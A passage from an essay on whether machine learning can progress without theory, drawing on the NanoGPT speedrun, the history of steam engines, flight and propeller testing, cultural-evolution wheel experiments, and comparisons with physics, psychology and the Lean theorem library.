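The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem of adding up gains from separate papers. *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), the public code repository for the speedrun's records, sets the task of training a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors must use the same text and submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck, but they can change almost anything else. Anyone can download the current record, change something and submit the result, so contributors measure each gain on top of all the earlier ones, which already excludes any overlap.

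Andrej Karpathy's version took 45 minutes in May 2024. By January 2025 the record was about three minutes, and the training run used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the next 70 records, which cut the time from 180.8 seconds to 67.6, by an average of only 1.4% each. Together they made training 2.7 times faster, slightly more than ten 10% gains would if they compounded perfectly. A single submission that combined several changes then cut the time to 39.9 seconds.

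The list also shows contributors undoing one another's work. In November 2024 they gave the network separate tables for reading tokens in and for predicting the next one, which saved more than a minute. For a later record, they went back to a single shared table and saved 2.5%. Soon afterwards, they set another record by starting training with a shared table and splitting it two thirds of the way through. A component's value depends on what surrounds it, as Gundlach and colleagues also found. The contest copes with this because somebody always retests the whole system.

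Shared code also passes on mistakes. In early 2026, an AI system called Station found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings. People had been building on that code for months without noticing.

Brunborg's own run, from October 2026, took 6.7 seconds and cut the record time by a larger proportion than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. While the main chips train the network, ordinary processors build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, recording which tokens follow each short sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and other works, this cut the loss from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, although most of the benefit came from ordinary phrases. Before neural networks, speech recognizers predicted text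 by counting which words followed which, so the fastest run depends on a method that the field had supposedly abandoned.

AI agents have started to compete too. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers a separate track for optimizers, the best of 18 models closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in about nine days. Many of the winning ideas are public and could have been in that model's training data, which may have helped it.

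### Which gains carried over to larger models

*Modded-NanoGPT* says that some of the contest's tricks are unlikely to work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on how extreme its output scores can become. But contributors tried the October 2024 version on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times larger. Training that model to match the full-sized GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, or about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same version was about three and a half times faster than Karpathy's. The two ratios measure slightly different things, but they suggest that most of the gain carried over.

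Muon has spread furthest. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, introduced it with Jeremy Bernstein in October 2024, and it cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It grew out of an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10 and theoretical work by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse on an older optimizer called Shampoo. Less than a year later, the developers of the very large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were using it. Even if its advantage is smaller than first claimed, it clearly shows that a result from a small public contest can become part of the foundation for large models.

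Gundlach's blog post *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* looks at the contest as a whole. The training curves show similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. Unlike the Transformer, none of the techniques clearly helps more as models grow. Gundlach suspects that some are "scale-specific", working at only one size, such as a learning rate adjustment that suits a small network. Brunborg's hints may be partly scale-specific too, since a large model trained on far more text has already learned many common phrases.

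The post estimates that efficiency at the GPT-2 scale improved by about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026. Gundlach's paper gives nearly the same annual rate for small models between 2012 and 2023, but the agreement is partly accidental. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times, while the contest's rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach thinks it likely both that the contest exaggerates progress, because people have tuned everything to one target, and that the paper missed some innovations.

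### Disputes over the estimates

Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that newer models are also usually larger, and that correcting for this could reduce Ho's estimate of 22,000 about tenfold. That would put it below the 3,360 that Gundlach and colleagues reached from the other direction, but the two estimates are too imprecise to rank with much confidence.

Neither the contest nor Gundlach's experiments test changes in the training text. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in the main stage of training comes mostly from data. Gundlach estimates in a post that data could multiply the contest's gains by roughly another ten, but attributes much of this to better use of data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, while later teams used fresh text and chose a better amount of it. Better text in the same quantity might account for only a factor of two to four.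 These figures rest on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and on a test that may favor the newer dataset.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favored large scales and says that Gundlach and colleagues show this "conclusively". That seems too strong for such a long extrapolation. But the paper offers a different explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, which made those methods worth looking for. If compute had stayed flat, they might have found more ways to save it. The historical record can't settle this because compute never stayed flat for long.

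The measured gain also depends on the baseline. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about two times. Forecasters often multiply a model's compute by its algorithmic gain to get a single number called effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that this number hides differences between small and large scales, but uses it as a helpful simplification.

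All these methods measure reductions in compute only for things that an older system could already do. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They pointed out that this leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible, because earlier methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to do as well. More recently, training language models to follow instructions made them far more useful, but none of these totals include that improvement because it doesn't reduce the compute needed for the main stage of training.

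## Whether technology can keep improving without theory

Researchers found most of these efficiency gains by trial and measurement, with little theory to predict them. LeCun answered the alchemy charge by arguing that this is normal, since the steam engine and the airplane also worked before anyone could explain them. A critic can reply that both improved much further once engineers had a theory of how they worked, and historians have studied both machines closely enough to check this.

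### Steam before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Engineers later compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) gives duties for the main designs and a rule for converting them into efficiency, the share of the coal's heat that becomes work.

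| Engine | Duty (millions) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.8% |
| John Smeaton's improved version, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| James Watt's first engines, from 1776 | 18 | 2.7% |
| Watt's later engines | 26 | 3.9% |
| Cornish engines at Wheal Alfred mine, 1825 | 42 | 6.3% |

A bushel of coal weighed about 12% more in Cornwall than in Newcastle, so the last figure slightly overstates efficiency. Even so, efficiency rose about sevenfold before thermodynamics was useful to engineers.

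Smeaton got his improvement by a method close to an ablation study in machine learning. He surveyed the engines around Newcastle, built an experimental one at his house, and changed one part of it at a time. He then drew up a table of the best proportions for engines of each power.

Changing the engine's proportions could not remove the main source of waste. The cylinder had to stay hot to save fuel, but it had to cool on every stroke to condense the steam. Watt worked this out by experiment, helped by knowing that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. He had no general theory of engines, but he understood why this one wasted fuel, and adjusting its parts would not have led him to the condenser.

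Rules found by trial could also fail at a new size. Mårten Triewald had built several Newcomen engines in England before he built one at a Swedish mine in 1728. Its cylinder was wider than almost any before it, and the other parts were out of proportion to the cylinder. The engine kept breaking down, and the owners dismantled it in 1734.

Cornwall had the best steam engines of the early nineteenth century and something like a public leaderboard for them. From 1811, monthly reports listed design details for most of the county's pumping engines and their duty, the work done per bushel of coal. Average duty rose from about 20 million foot-pounds to more than 60 million by the mid-1840s, still without help from a theory of heat.

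### What thermodynamics added

In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French engineer Sadi Carnot complained that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that people were trying to improve them "almost by chance". He asked whether there was a limit to how much work an engine could get from heat.

Carnot imagined a gas in a cylinder that takes in heat from a hot body while it expands. The gas keeps expanding without taking in more heat until it is as cold as a second body, gives up heat to that body while the piston compresses it, and warms up again under further compression. Every step can run in reverse, so the same engine can use work to carry heat from the cold body back to the hot one. If another engine got more work from the same heat, part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body. The two engines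 together would then produce work forever without fuel. Carnot ruled this out and concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever substance the engine uses.

In modern form, with temperatures measured from absolute zero, the limit is

maximum efficiency = (T_hot − T_cold) / T_hot.

Steam at atmospheric pressure is at 373 degrees on this scale. An engine using this steam with a condenser at 313 degrees can turn at most 16% of the heat into work. Cornish boilers ran at about 40 pounds per square inch, which puts the steam near 413 degrees and raises the limit to 24%. Engineers could use the formula to calculate how much improvement was still possible, and to see that it would come from hotter steam and a larger fall in temperature.

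Thermodynamics relies on the idea of a reversible process, which no machine can achieve. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, even calls the idea internally contradictory, since the process has to stay in perfect balance while it changes. Theorists who study infinitely wide networks also rely on an unachievable idealization, so their approach has a respected precedent.

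The theory also began with a false account of heat. Carnot, like most of his contemporaries, thought heat was a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes through a mill. Measurements seemed to support this view. George Lee, a mill owner near Manchester, compared the heat leaving his boiler with the heat reaching his condenser and found them nearly equal. But his engine turned only about 2.5% of the heat into work, and his measurements were too rough to show such a small loss. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius abandoned the idea that heat is a fluid but kept Carnot's limit on engine efficiency.

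For decades the theory had no effect on engine design, because engineers found it too abstract. William Rankine did not publish a manual for them until 1859, and even then they combined its advice with rules of thumb. Nuvolari's account therefore supports LeCun's claim about the order of events.

Cornish engineers, working without a theory, also dropped a good idea, Arthur Woolf's compound engine, which expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. At Wheal Alfred in 1825, a new Woolf engine and a new single-cylinder engine did the same amount of work per bushel of coal. Woolf's cost more to build and maintain, so the engineers abandoned it. The test was fair, but a compound engine saves fuel only at pressures above about 60 pounds per square inch, and Cornish engines ran below that.

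Steam cools as it expands, and so do the cylinder walls. Some of the next charge of steam then condenses on the cold metal and is wasted. Compounding, which splits the expansion between two cylinders, reduces this waste because the temperature changes less in each. But engineers thought that the pressure of steam did the work and that heat merely produced the steam, so they had no reason to expect compounding to be worthwhile at higher pressures. They made the same kind of mistake as researchers who judge a network design on small models when its advantage grows with scale.

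Engineers working by trial and error eventually returned to compounding, which John McNaught revived in the mid-1840s, well before Rankine's manual. The lack of theory held engines back, but so did Watt, who feared explosions and opposed high pressure, and whose patent blocked other designs until 1800.

*The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes theory as pointing engineers in the most fruitful direction, which seems about right for steam. Theory did more for some later machines. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's limit and tried to design an engine that came closer to it. His ideal cycle proved impractical, and he needed about four years of experiments, but his 1897 engine turned about 26% of its fuel's heat into work. The best steam plants reached about 31% in the 1920s.

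### Flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright's glider of 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated. They had used the standard formula of the time:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here C depends on the shape and angle of the wing, and k is a constant for air pressure that dates back to Smeaton, the engineer who had improved Newcomen's engine. The accepted value of k was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. For a wing of 300 square feet at 25 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, this gives 469 pounds of lift. The true value of k is close to 0.0033, which gives 309 pounds.

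That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 miniature wings. Their balance compared the lift of each wing with the force on a flat plate in the same wind, so errors in k and in the wind speed mostly cancelled out. The resulting tables showed that long, narrow wings worked better than short, broad ones. The brothers roughly doubled the ratio of length to width for their 1902 glider, which flew well. They then reused the tables to design propellers by treating each blade as a wing that moves in a spiral.

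The Wrights had no theory of why a wing lifts, but they made progress by tracing a failure to its source and measuring one thing at a time, rather than by tinkering until something worked. Rahimi and Recht were asking for roughly this kind of experiment, so the airplane is a better example for them than for LeCun.

The theory came from Ludwig Prandtl in Germany. Earlier mathematicians had treated air as having no friction, and their equations absurdly predicted that a body moving steadily through it would feel no drag. In 1904 Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface. By 1919 he had also worked out how the air that spills around the tips of a wing adds drag. For an ideal wing with lift coefficient C_L and length-to-width ratio A, the added drag coefficient is

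C_L² / (πA).

Doubling the ratio halves this part of the drag, which explains what the Wrights had measured. Prandtl's group tested wings with seven different ratios and used the theory to correct the results to a single ratio. The corrected measurements fell almost on one curve. Designers could therefore test a wing section once and calculate how it would perform on a longer or shorter wing, while the Wrights would have had to test each wing.

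### Propellers and systematic testing

The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti (1990), in *What engineers know and how they know it*, made famous a kind of knowledge that lies between these two extremes. One chapter covers the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Existing propeller theories weren't accurate enough for design, so Durand and Lesley systematically varied the shape of the blades, the air speed and the rotation speed, and measured the performance of each combination. Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, says that engineers still use the method.

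The tests relied on one piece of theory. If friction and the compression of air matter little, the efficiency of a given shape depends only on the ratio

J = V / (nD),

where V is the speed through the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Suppose a propeller 2.4 metres wide turns 20 times a second on an airplane flying at 30 metres a second. J is then 0.625. A model 0.9 metres wide in a wind of 15 metres a second has the same J at about 27 turns a second, so its efficiency should be about the same. The ratio replaced three variables with one and allowed engineers to use results from small models for full-sized propellers.

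Durand and Lesley's results therefore pass most of the tests for a foundation. Other engineers could combine the charts with data on engines and airframes to choose a propeller for an airplane that nobody had built yet. But they couldn't use the charts for shapes outside the range tested. Scaling laws are useful and limited in much the same way.

Vincenti regarded such results as a distinct form of knowledge, not as unfinished science. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti*, he had earlier said the same of what engineers learned building the Britannia Bridge, knowledge that later helped others design all-metal aircraft. But he didn't think experiment could replace theory. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers use the two together, partly to find out how far they can trust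 a theory in design.

Wind tunnels also produced gains that depended on the airplane. In 1928 the US government's aeronautics laboratory tested metal covers for air-cooled engines, and the tenth design greatly reduced drag. NASA's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* notes that this cover suited the two airplanes that made it famous but would have helped a Stinson airplane much less, which few people outside the profession understood.

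### Mokyr's claim

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. *The New Knowledge Economy*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes them as propositional knowledge of how nature works and prescriptive knowledge of how to use techniques. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. The base can be as narrow as the fact that the technique works. Mokyr argues that a technique with a narrow base is hard to improve or adapt to new conditions, so progress tends to stop soon after the first success. On his account, the Industrial Revolution kept going, when earlier bursts of invention had not, because the base was getting wider.

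The history of scurvy fits the claim well. The British navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in 1795, and the disease nearly disappeared. Nobody knew which part of the juice prevented scurvy, and most people credited the acid. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as sour but contain much less vitamin C. Faster ships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so nobody noticed the mistake until a British Arctic expedition came down with the disease in 1875. Doctors then began to doubt that citrus fruit had ever worked, and the confusion lasted until experiments on guinea pigs in 1907.

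The Cornish engines are evidence against Mokyr's view. Their average duty tripled in about thirty years, while the engineers misunderstood what drove them. The average did stop rising in the late 1840s and then fell, as Mokyr would predict, but the mines were also getting deeper and the engines older. Farmers likewise bred much larger sheep and cattle in the eighteenth century, more than a hundred years before genetics.

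A defender of Mokyr can reply that Cornish engineers knew a great deal about boilers, valves and the behavior of steam, so their base was wider than it looks. This may be true, but nobody has a way to measure how wide a base is, so it's easy to call one wide just because a technique kept improving. The claim is safer as a statement about how well techniques cope with change. Cornish engineers improved one kind of machine that did one job, but they missed the design that would have worked better at higher pressures, and the navy's cure failed when somebody changed the fruit.

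### The wheel experiment

Techniques and understanding usually improve together, so historical cases can't separate the two. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tried to do so in a laboratory in Lille, France, and published the results in 2019.

Their apparatus was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible wheels. The wheel's speed depends on its inertia and its balance. Moving the weights closer to the axle reduces inertia, which makes the wheel easier to spin. Moving the top and right-hand weights further out puts the wheel off balance, which gives it a better start. These two effects conflict, so the best wheel is a compromise.

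Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster and earned more money for higher speeds. The students worked in chains of five, and each received the previous student's last two wheels and the speeds those wheels reached. In the 14 chains that passed on only this information, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap.

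After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth averaged 4.47, so understanding had not improved along the chains even though the wheels had.

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next one. Speed rose about as much as before. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 15 got one about inertia, 17 got one about balance, 18 got an irrelevant one, and only six got one that covered both principles. Students with the inertia theory mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about inertia and worse on questions about balance. Students with the balance theory showed the opposite pattern.

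The narrower range of wheels probably caused this. Some students given no theory happened to try only balanced wheels, and they too understood inertia better than balance. A partial theory had stopped people from seeing evidence for the part it left out. The gain and the loss cancelled out on this small problem, but the loss could be much larger with dozens of variables. The first explanation of batch normalization could have narrowed researchers' choices in the same way.

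### Retests and objections

A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak noticed that one of the test's three possible answers, that there was no difference between the two wheels, was always wrong. The team's paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, explains that people who expected all three answers to be equally common would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The team rebuilt the wheel and wrote a longer test without this option. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

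The objection is fair, but the extra answer would have lowered scores at both the start and the end of each chain. It could more easily blur a rise in understanding than hide it completely.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the prediction test rose only slightly, even without the faulty option, and were unrelated to the speed of people's wheels. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. They also note that the participants already knew some physics from school and chose their wheels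 on a screen without handling them.

The finding about speed has thus held up in two retests, unlike the finding about understanding. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Olivier Morin, a researcher outside the original team, who observed that the students had avoided obviously bad arrangements. They understood something, even if they couldn't pass the test. Derex and his colleagues accept that reasoning helps. They claim only that a technology can improve without its users' understanding improving too, and the Lille results still give that claim some support.

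None of the three teams changed the track. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding matters most when conditions change, since someone who has only copied a technique doesn't know what to alter. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) tested a related idea with 1,093 people in an online fishing game. Players chose a bait and left advice for the next generation, and the advice of more successful players was more likely to be passed on. In half the groups, each bait tended to catch the same fish throughout, while in the other half the baits swapped fish every generation.

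After six generations, 95.5% of messages in the stable groups named a bait and only 23.6% named a fish. In the changing groups, 78.7% named a fish, so the next players knew what to aim for but had to find the bait themselves. Players had adapted their advice to the conditions, although nobody had told them that conditions could change. But most messages in the changing groups also described which bait caught which fish, and that information was out of date by the time the next players read it. Only the stable groups clearly improved over the generations.

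### How far deep learning resembles these cases

Deep learning is better suited to progress by trial than any of these technologies. A contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun can test a change in about a minute, while Durand and Lesley spent ten years on propellers. Researchers can also record every weight in a network at every step, which is more than Lee could do with the heat that disappeared in his engine. Cornish engineers tripled their engines' average duty with monthly reports and a wrong theory, so machine learning researchers can probably make a lot of progress without a correct one.

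The comparison is less reassuring for the largest models, because their developers have to extrapolate from small ones, as Triewald did when he built a larger engine than he was used to. Durand and Lesley could extrapolate safely because they had a simple ratio for working out when a small propeller would behave like a large one. Researchers can use scaling laws and μP to predict some effects of size on neural networks, but they don't yet have a ratio that covers every effect.

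Conditions also change more for language models than they did for a Cornish pump, because people keep giving the models new tasks. A training method that raised scores on last year's tasks may rely on something that only happened to accompany success, as the navy did when it relied on the acidity of lime juice to prevent scurvy. Complete records don't prevent this mistake, because somebody still has to know which of billions of numbers to look at. Measuring the acid precisely would not have shown the navy that its lime juice had too little vitamin C.

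Engineers also have nothing like Carnot's limit for neural networks. The lowest possible loss in Chinchilla's formula comes from a curve fitted to training runs, not from a law that holds for every possible design. If improvements to the current architecture stopped, its developers couldn't tell whether they were close to the best any network can do or had missed a better design, comparable to the compound engine in steam power.

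## Comparison with physics, mathematics and psychology

Physics has many results that everyone accepts and uses. Engineers, for example, design power stations without retesting Carnot's limit. Psychology has far fewer such results, even though psychologists also run careful experiments, so careful experiments alone can't be enough to settle a question.

### Chains of instruments

In 1994 the sociologist Randall Collins attributed the difference to the equipment that researchers pass on to one another. He called the natural sciences "high-consensus, rapid-discovery science" because their researchers keep making discoveries and mostly agree about the earlier ones. Collins dated this pattern to seventeenth-century Europe, when, in his view, researchers began to modify existing instruments to produce new phenomena. Each modified instrument gave the next researcher a place to start. He concluded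 that observation was not the cause, because people had observed nature carefully long before the seventeenth century without reaching the same agreement.

The vacuum pump began one such chain. In the 1850s better pumps let physicists remove nearly all the air from a glass tube, and they found that an electric current through the tube produced strange rays. They argued for years about whether the rays were waves or particles. Heinrich Hertz tried to bend them with an electric field in 1883 and failed, because too much gas remained in his tube. J. J. Thomson succeeded in 1897 with a better vacuum and identified the electron. Wilhelm Röntgen had meanwhile discovered X-rays with a similar tube, and from 1912 physicists used X-rays to map the positions of atoms in crystals.

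Collins attributed agreement to what scientists reward. A physicist earns more prestige by finding something new with the latest equipment than by continuing an old argument. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Thomson's better vacuum also settled the argument. Collins doubted that the social sciences would reach much agreement without a similar chain of equipment, and he suggested AI might help supply one.

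*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) looks for Collins's pattern in research on language processing. If researchers agree more, they should use fewer citations to defend their work against rivals. If they share a line of methods, they should increasingly cite the same papers for methods and comparisons. The study reports a significant rise in consensus, which it attributes to shared evaluations and statistical methods borrowed from electrical engineering. This explanation fits the history of DARPA's contests. But fewer comparisons with rivals could also mean that researchers were not checking their work against the best systems, as happened in document search.

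Shared code works much like Collins's instruments, most clearly in the NanoGPT speedrun. More compute has produced new phenomena too. In 2020 OpenAI found that GPT-3 was much better than smaller models at learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Research on what a particular model can do differs from physics because the object of study changes. A physicist with a better instrument is still studying the same electrons, so a new measurement can correct an old one. A larger language model is both a new instrument and a new object of study, so a finding about GPT-2 may not hold for its successors. Research on training is closer to physics. Kaplan and Hoffmann both measured the relationship between model size, data and loss, so Hoffmann's later work could correct Kaplan's.

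### How well repeated measurements agree

It is easy to assume that physicists' measurements agree and psychologists' don't. In 1987 Hedges, in *How Hard Is Hard Science, How Soft Is Soft Science?*, tested this with a statistic that both fields use, known in physics as Birge's ratio. Suppose k laboratories measure the same quantity. Laboratory i reports a value T_i and a standard error S_i, which is the typical size of its chance error. T̄ is the average of the values, with more weight on the more precise ones. Then

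R = [Σ (T_i − T̄)² / S_i²] / (k − 1).

If the laboratories' results differ only by chance, the ratio R should be about 1. If four laboratories report 9.9, 10.0, 10.2 and 10.3, each with a standard error of 0.1, R is 3.3, so their results differ by more than their stated errors can easily explain.

Hedges took 13 reviews of particle masses and lifetimes from the Particle Data Group, which has collected such measurements since 1957. He compared them with 13 reviews from psychology and education, on subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability, school desegregation, and whether teachers' expectations affect children's IQ.

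| | Particle physics | Psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio, all studies | 2.11 | 2.09 |
| Reviews with significant disagreement | 6 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Studies then removed | 34% | 4.3% |
| Average ratio after removal | 1.43 | 1.32 |

Hedges's text also reports six psychology reviews that pass the usual threshold, but his table shows seven. The physicists removed results for several reasons, such as a missing standard error, preliminary data or a conflict with other results. Hedges removed psychology studies only when they disagreed with the rest.

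The similarity shows less than it seems to, because the ratio compares disagreement with the errors that researchers report, and those errors are usually much larger in psychology. Three studies that find effects of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.3, have a ratio of 1, so they count as perfectly consistent even though one found no effect and another found a fairly large one. The four laboratories in the earlier example count as disagreeing, although their results are all within 2% of the average.

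Hedges expected this objection and answered that precision is hard to compare when a test score has no natural zero, and that physical measurements can also be badly wrong. One laboratory measured how well a sample of the metal gadolinium conducts heat, in 1967 and again in 1969. It claimed an accuracy of 1% the first time and 0.5% the second, but the results differed by up to 500%.

His choice of reviews probably favored psychology. He picked rigorous ones, and several already allowed for effects to differ between groups, such as age groups, which removes some of the disagreement between studies. He said the comparison was only an illustration. Later evidence has been less favorable. In 2015 a large team of psychologists reported on its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Published studies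 can agree partly because journals rejected the ones that found no effect.

Hedges's more useful point for AI is that results can be consistent without building on one another. He distinguished agreement between repeated experiments from theoretical cumulativeness, where later work extends and unifies earlier work, and he measured only agreement. When physicists' measurements conflict, they usually look for a fault in the experiments, because they have good reason to trust the theory. Psychologists often have no theory they can trust that much, and neither do most machine learning researchers. Many AI papers would not qualify for Hedges's comparison, because they report a single training run with no standard error, and the Particle Data Group leaves out such results.

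Meehl (1990) also points out that a theory in physics usually predicts a number, so a more precise experiment is a harder test. In psychology, better experiments make weak theories easier to confirm, because these theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups are almost never exactly equal, so a large enough study will nearly always find a difference, and even a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting its direction.

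"Our method beats the baseline" is a weak prediction, because two different networks almost never have exactly the same true accuracy, and with a big enough test set one of them will be significantly better. Scaling laws and the edge of stability predict numbers, as theories in physics do. Because Kaplan's formula predicted numbers, researchers could find out that it was wrong.

### Newell's twenty questions

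Allen Newell worked in both psychology and AI and thought the two fields were in very different states. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) commented on a symposium of experimental psychologists. He admired their papers but worried that they would not add up to anything. From memory, he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions that guided their experiments, such as nature versus nurture and serial versus parallel processing.

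Allen Newell's 1973 paper "You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win" takes its title from a parlour game in which a player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, provided each question stays settled. Newell thought that in psychology the issues only became "muddier and muddier".

Newell took an example from a research article that reached him while he was preparing his comments. People hear three items in the left ear and, at the same time, three others in the right. They find it easier to repeat everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to repeat the items in pairs. Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears, and hundreds of papers had followed over 18 years. The new article proposed instead that memories fade, and that the order of reporting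 changes how long people must remember each item before repeating it. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

He blamed the problem partly on people's freedom to do a task in different ways. An experimenter who doesn't know which method people used can always reinterpret the result. Averaging makes this worse. If ten people each learn a rule in a single moment, a different person on each of ten trials, their average score rises by ten points per trial, as if they had all learned gradually. A benchmark average can mislead in the same way. A model that scores 80% may have worked out some answers and reproduced others from its training text, and the score doesn't show how many of each.

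Newell also complained that psychologists carried very little from one paper to the next. They usually kept only which side of an either-or question the results supported, and dropped the details needed to tell whether two experiments were comparable.

Newell proposed three remedies. The first was to build complete models, programs that carry out the whole experimental task and specify the order of the steps. The second was to choose one complex task, such as chess, and design every experiment to contribute to a full account of it. Donald Dansereau had done something like this for mental multiplication, with problems such as 17 × 638. He measured the time for each memory and arithmetic step in separate small experiments, then used those values in his model instead of adjusting them until the model fit. The third was to write a single program that could read the instructions for many different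 experiments and perform them all.

Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, answered about six years later that psychologists could win the game. He based this on new papers about how people produce speech. One of them, by Saul Sternberg and colleagues, compared speaking with typing and found that in both tasks, each extra item in a prepared sequence delayed its start by a roughly constant amount. A pattern that appears in two such different tasks gives later theories much more to explain than a verdict for one side does. But it is only one pattern, and Newell's complaint was about how all the patterns fit together.

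### Whether benchmark research repeats the pattern

Newell thought AI was doing better. He said the field had "the ingredients of accumulation", because researchers kept producing programs that did everything the earlier ones did and more. His main example was Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss a simulated table of toy blocks in ordinary English. Although it did more than its predecessors, researchers never managed to extend it far beyond the blocks, and Winograd later gave up on the approach.

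Benchmark research avoids part of Newell's problem because complete programs compete on one task, which combines his first two remedies. The speedrun does this especially well. Current language models resemble his third remedy, since a single program reads the instructions for thousands of tasks and attempts them all. But Newell wanted researchers to specify the model's steps so that they would learn something about the mechanism from each experiment, and they haven't specified the steps by which language models do these tasks.

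The pattern recurs when each paper has its own baseline. The many Transformer modifications resemble Newell's list of phenomena, since each is apparently real in its own paper but few are useful together. It also recurs in either-or questions about models, such as whether they reason or only match patterns. Newell would probably reply that a model may do both, depending on the question, and that averaging over the two hides the answer. Benchmark research therefore accumulates working systems fairly well, but explanations about as badly as the psychology that worried Newell.

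### Theorems and the Lean library

Mathematicians can reuse a theorem without reading its proof, once they have checked that its conditions hold. Machine learning researchers, for example, can rely on the inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, as long as they fix their models before seeing any scores. Rahimi and other critics say that most deep learning methods lack a theorem's clear statement of where it applies.

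A published proof can be wrong, though, and some are too long for anyone to check alone. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages by many mathematicians. Lean, a programming language for definitions and proofs, reduces this risk. A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩

The claim, just before :=, is that n + n is even for every natural number n. The proof, just after it, supplies n as the number that gives n + n when added to itself. A small program at the core of Lean checks every step. Anyone can then write "double_even 7" to use the fact that 7 + 7 is even, without proving it again.

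Volunteers maintain Mathlib, a shared library of more than 200,000 theorems that build on one another in this way. When somebody changes a definition, computers recheck the proofs that depend on it and immediately flag any that no longer work. Shared code in machine learning has no such protection, which is how the speedrun's ignored setting went unnoticed. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so people still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

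Marr hoped AI results would last as theorems do, and Mathlib is about as close to that ideal as any field has come. The Next Web reports that the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, gives automatic checking as one reason AI companies are interested in mathematics.

### Proved but not understood

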